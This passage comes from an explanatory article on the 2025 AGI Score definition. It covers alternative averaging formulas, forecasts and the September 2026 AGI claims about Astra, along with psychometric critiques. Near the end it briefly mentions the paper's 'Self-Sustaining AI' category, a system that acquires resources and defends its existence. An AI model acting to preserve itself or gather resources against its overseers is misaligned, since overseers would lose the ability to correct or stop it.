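| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra solved almost the whole benchmark, at lower cost, when it could reuse its earlier work. It only had to remember that work until the task ended, which is much easier than recalling something in a new session after two days' worth of other experience. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation while solving a problem but discards it afterwards, so nothing accumulates across tasks. Astra is far more capable than GPT-5, but it shares the weakness that led to GPT-5's score of zero.

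### Whether to add the scores up

In the definition paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to horsepower and warn that an engine is limited by its weakest parts. The AGI Score does not reflect this limit, because a point in one domain counts the same as a point in any other. They acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, which is one reason they recommend the full profile over the total.

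Fourati, a researcher at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, proposes changing the arithmetic instead. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages controlled by a number *p*. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores as percentages, the formula is:

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean, which equals the AGI Score. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest domains. At *p* = 0, where the formula would require dividing by zero, its limit is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest single score.

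A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90% (900 ÷ 10) and a geometric mean of 0% (the tenth root of 100⁹ × 0).

Fourati does not think any single value of *p* is right, so he proposes averaging AGIₚ over all values from −1 to 1. The system in the example would score about 36%. His results for the two OpenAI models, based on the version of the paper that gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, are as follows.

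| Model | Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | Geometric (*p* = 0) | Harmonic (*p* = −1) | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, even though it scored zero in one domain, because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Otherwise, a single zero would make the whole mean zero. He compares this number to the smallest competence a test could detect, but its size is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times smaller would lower GPT-5's geometric mean to about 8%. His proposed score is much less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% with a true zero.

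A more serious difficulty is that the stricter averages rise steeply just above zero. If the system in the example earned a single point for memory storage, for instance by recalling short texts, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 79%. Similarly, counting the notes discussed above as memory would add 3 points to GPT-5's AGI Score but raise its geometric mean from 0% to about 54%. Fourati simulates a similar change, raising memory storage from 0% to 30% in a hypothetical "GPT-6?", and presents the large gain as a sign that repairing the weakest ability matters most. The steep rise also means that his measure depends heavily on a disputed rule that hardly affects the simple sum.

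The result also depends on how finely the tester divides abilities. When Fourati takes geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero because the model failed on phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgment. Its reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every sub-skill has equal weight. He concludes that even 24% is generous. But a person with no sense of rhythm can still follow a conversation, and a deaf person would have a geometric mean of zero across the ten domains without lacking general intelligence. The formula treats weaknesses that limit everything else a system does the same as weaknesses that matter only for a few tasks.

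To support his scores, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% is to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions of it scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard their designers made them, and there is no reason it should equal a share of general intelligence. Fourati also applies his measure to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, but he cautions that such a figure is a poor measure of progress towards AGI when the benchmarks omit abilities such as long-term memory.

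His criticism of the sum is stronger than his replacement for it, because no formula applied to the ten scores can show how far poor memory holds a system back. Finding that out would take experiments that vary the system's memory and measure the effect on long tasks, as the two arrangements for ARC-AGI-3 do on a small scale.

### Forecasts and the claims of September 2026

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Progress since GPT-5 has to be judged from other tests, some of which overlap with theirs.

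In an article with Hiscott published on 22 October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This was much sooner than the decade or so that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently suggested. The definition paper called a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

The dates Khoja forecast have not yet arrived, but his reasoning can be compared with events. He and Hiscott expected "business-as-usual" research to fix nearly every gap, including those in vision, hearing, speed and hallucinations. The exception was memory storage, which they expected to need a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024 but less fundamental than the pretrained transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots.

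The first part of that forecast has held up well in the areas with results to compare. By late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 81.4% on CharXiv, a test of reading charts, according to figures that Fourati reprints from Google. The definition requires 80%, and GPT-5.1 scored 69.5%. On a test of understanding computer screens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%, up from 11.4% for its predecessor. The definition paper links ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, the one part of reasoning in which GPT-5 scored zero, so Astra's results on that test are relevant here. Evidence of the breakthrough in memory is harder to find, and the account of Astra discarding its notation suggests that it had not happened by September 2026. Memory storage is worth only 10 points, so a system could reach 90% without it, but it would need at least half of those points to reach Khoja's threshold of 95%.

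Astra's release nevertheless led two industry leaders to declare that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu reports that when one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

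AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to psychometric batteries. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize warns against treating success on that benchmark as proof of AGI. Also, nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

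The society also distinguishes what Astra can do alone from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet checked the solution. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Score likewise describes the profile of a single system, so a company cannot combine the best results of several.

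Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the definition, answered Huang within hours. He objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as the consultancy Forrester recounts in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The criteria Marcus then cited came from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, not from the definition's ten domains. Under the bet, success at eight of ten difficult tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, since several of the tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The charge has some merit, because Marcus had co-authored a definition meant to prevent that. He could have made a simpler case from the definition by asking whether Astra remembers what a user taught it two days earlier.

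## Where critics disagree with the definition

Huang and Marcus argued over whether a particular model had reached AGI. Other critics object to the 2025 definition itself, beginning with its use of a theory of human intelligence.

### Does a theory of human differences apply to machines?

CHC describes how people differ from one another. Its broad abilities come from correlations across thousands of test-takers, and a correlation across people need not hold within any one of them. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but when one person speeds up, that person makes more errors. Similarly, the fluid reasoning factor shows that people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on another. It does not show that a brain has a separate component for reasoning, let alone that a language model has one.

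How much this criticism matters depends on what the AGI Score is supposed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues could treat CHC as a well-researched checklist of things people can do. They could then test whether a system recalls a phone number after two days, for example, without assuming anything about how the system works. But they say they investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". A test can show this only if it measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

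Psychometricians call this requirement measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper, gives the formal condition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the test score, F is the distribution of scores, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, and g here means the test-taker's group, not the general factor. The equation means people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. An arithmetic test written in English fails this condition if some test-takers calculate well but read English badly, because their low scores partly reflect their English. According to the position paper, comparisons between populations are not valid without invariance.

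The clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not sort into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. This is only indirect evidence about ability tests, because a model can solve a calculus problem correctly even if its contradictory answers about its personality are uninformative.

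Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They gave ten models adapted versions of three human tests. The AGI Score also uses two of these, Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the third, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had their earlier moves available, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no information.

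The Raven's results showed a similar reversal. People in an earlier study had solved 81% of the picture puzzles, but those who tried the new text puzzles solved only about 44%. The models did better with text. The human samples were tiny, and the text puzzles were not translations of the picture puzzles. Even so, the results suggest that a low working memory score can come from trouble holding on to information in people and from trouble using information already in front of them in models.

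Reddy (2025) makes a more sweeping criticism in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*. He tested models on questions based on CHC and concluded that comparing human and machine intelligence is meaningless, but his data do not support that conclusion. On crystallized knowledge, every model scored 100% when answers had to match the expected ones exactly, but only 25% to 62% when another AI model judged whether they were correct. An exact match should almost always count as correct, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the scoring.

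### Is there a general factor in machines?

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI models in place of people. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three abilities rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests representing four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Domain-specific knowledge merged with reading and writing into a single group. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general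 factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models absorbed in training.

Gignac had also argued, with the psychologist Eva Szodorai, that "general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of correlations, not to a human level of ability. Under that definition, even a population of weak models can show general intelligence, and no single model's score can show whether AGI has arrived.

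Later, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a dominant factor across the benchmarks of a public leaderboard, and Haznitrama and colleagues found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It is less clear what this factor means. If two test scores each correlate at .9 with a model's size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at .9 × .9 = .81. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, but that factor would simply be size.

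In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) concludes that something like this has happened. Kearns built an alternative model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It fitted the results of an open leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. Ilić and Gignac had also found that larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac's study for a similar link between capability and the computing power used in training, not as support for the ten domains.

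Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor is weakening. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, for example in code or step-by-step reasoning. But seven models per period is a small sample, and scores on some of the benchmarks were approaching the maximum, which reduces correlations.

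Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But when five tests depend almost equally on a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −.25, and his average was −.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern of individual correlations may still be informative.

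These studies do little to weaken the case for the AGI Score, which has no general factor. GPT-5's profile raises a more practical problem. A psychologist can infer a good deal about a person from a few tests, since someone who excels at multivariable calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday. The same inference fails for GPT-5. That is a good reason to test machines on many abilities, as the definition requires, but it also makes each test weaker evidence of a wider ability than it would be in a person.

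In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from a different branch of psychology, the study of babies and animals. Researchers in that field cannot assume that a correct response has the usual human explanation. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was reacting to the questioner's body language and failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The definition paper's advice to reword questions is a limited check of the same kind.

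McGrew's published replies to critics of CHC predate the AGI definition, and a reply from him to the AGI definition's critics is hard to find. But McGrew distinguishes between a factor that summarises people's scores and a mechanism that causes them, and Krakauer applies much the same distinction to AI.

### Is a well-educated adult the right standard?

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that AI systems already have general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

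According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and his co-authors hold that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. They also reject several reasons for excluding machines. In their view, hallucinations do not rule out intelligence, since people have false memories too, and a body is not necessary, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio.

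The 2025 definition is far stricter, because a system must succeed in every domain. David Duffy, a reader of the Daily Nous article, compared chatbots' memory failures to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs the formation of new memories. He argued that such a deficit does not stop someone from being generally intelligent. Under the definition, however, a person with severe amnesia would lose most of the 10 points for memory storage and could not reach 100%.

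Part of this dispute therefore comes from asking different questions about the same systems. Chen and his co-authors ask whether a system has general intelligence at all, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it matches a healthy and highly proficient adult across the full range of cognitive abilities. GPT-5 could have general intelligence by Chen's standard and still fall 43 points short of Hendrycks's.

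Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, likewise separates generality from level of ability. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI before companies adopted it, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

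The best argument for the adult standard is that it is definite enough to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 audit by J. E. Aguilera Briones, rated definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a public dispute. The 2025 definition received the top mark on three of five criteria: whether it can be turned into a test, whether it requires breadth, and whether it specifies a standard of comparison. Only the approach behind the ARC-AGI puzzles did as well. One person did all the scoring, and the mark for the standard of comparison looks generous, since nobody has measured the performance of well-educated adults on the full battery.

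The audit also shows that comparing a model with a well-educated adult can lead to opposite conclusions about AGI. A model might qualify through mathematics, writing and coding alone if AGI means outperforming that adult on many tasks, but GPT-5 clearly falls short if it means matching the adult in all ten domains. Anyone who claims AGI based on this comparison has to say which standard they are using.

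Some philosophers who commented on the *Nature* article object to any test based only on performance. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass a written test without being intelligent. He argued that knowing a human brain produced a good answer supports the inference that the person is intelligent, and that this support is missing for a machine. His objection also applies to the AGI Score. It resembles the problem of measurement invariance, because in both cases the same answers may come from very different processes. Private test questions make stored answers less useful, but they cannot show that a machine solves a problem the way a person does.

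Other critics would measure learning instead of performance. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, defines AGI as an "artificial scientist" that can adapt with limited resources. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and should learn and reason better than people from far less material. On either view, the AGI Score leaves out something essential, because a system that learned calculus from one textbook would get the same 2 points as one that needed millions of worked examples.

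Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took one. That is true of chess, where the game stays the same. Efficiency matters more for someone investigating a new disease, because there may be only a few cases to learn from. The 2025 definition partly covers this kind of learning through memory storage and adaptation, but neither limits the data or computing power used to build the system.

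### What might the tasks miss?

Factor analysis can find only abilities on which people differ. If everyone gets full marks on a task, the scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. A theory built on factor analysis may therefore leave out skills that nearly all adults share, even if machines lack them.

The definition may also leave out consistency. When Haznitrama and colleagues ran the easier picture version of the box task three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, while people stayed near the top of the scale. The AGI Score has no separate points for doing equally well on the same task twice, and evaluators can decide whether to require repeated success before awarding a point. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their account of intelligence is not exhaustive and that other collections of tasks are possible.

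Aguilera Briones found that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. In a human test the examiner always sets the tasks, so the question hardly arises. A machine could in principle score 100% without ever starting anything on its own. "A Definition of AGI" suggests that such a machine would still count as AGI, because it gives a separate name, "Self-Sustaining AI", to a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. The paper's closest test of initiative is whether a system keeps following a user's preferences without a reminder.

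Chen and his co-authors compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when someone consulted it. Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous article, thought they reached this conclusion too quickly. He considers it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them. The 2025 definition is compatible with either view, but Aguilera Briones is right that it should specify one, since the choice could determine whether a system qualifies as AGI.

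The paper rules out external tools and counts internet search as a workaround, but GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that let it reason at length before answering some questions. This can also be seen as a workaround, in which a system uses its strength in writing to make up for weak reasoning. The paper criticises some workarounds as inefficient and expensive, and long reasoning can be both. A better justification for treating the two differently is that search brings in outside information while reasoning uses what the model already has, but the paper does not set out such a rule.

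Krakauer thinks the ban on tools is a mistake. He compares it to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write, and argues that much of what is distinctive about human thought depends on tools such as writing and mathematical notation. His objection is stronger when the goal is to measure what a complete product can do than when it is to find out which part of the product is responsible.

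Another question is how many parts a system may have. Four models might each fail most of the tests but pass all of them by working together, with one storing memories for the rest. From the outside, the group could be as capable as a well-educated adult, but it would fail if the evaluator treated the shared memory as an external tool. A score of 100% could therefore be good evidence of AGI even though a lower score would not always rule it out.

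A framework called LAPITHS shows how much depends on such choices even when researchers start from the same theory. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also use CHC to measure a system's generality, but they reduce it to five domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language and verbal knowledge, and sensory and motor abilities. A system scores 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partially and 0 for not covering it. The sensory and motor domain counts for half of the total because of the importance of the body in human thought, and the other four share the remaining half:

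Generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

The table applies the formula to three invented systems.

| System | Each cognitive domain | Sensory and motor | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with full cognitive coverage and no body | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robot with partial coverage of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot with full coverage but no lasting memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |

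The chatbot and the less capable robot get the same result, although the chatbot would do much better on the AGI Score, which does not measure physical abilities. The forgetful robot gets full marks for generality but could not score above 90% on the AGI Score. LAPITHS covers memory and speed in a separate comparison with human performance. There, a system loses credit for being better than people as well as for being worse, whereas the AGI Score never penalises a system for exceeding the human level. If a system's accuracy is 20 percentage points above the human average, it scores 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, the same as it would at 20 points below.

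These differences follow from different aims. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system can do what people do. Da Pelo and colleagues want to know whether it can help explain how people think, so they count superhuman accuracy against it. Both teams took their list of abilities from CHC, but each had to decide which abilities to test and how much weight to give each one.
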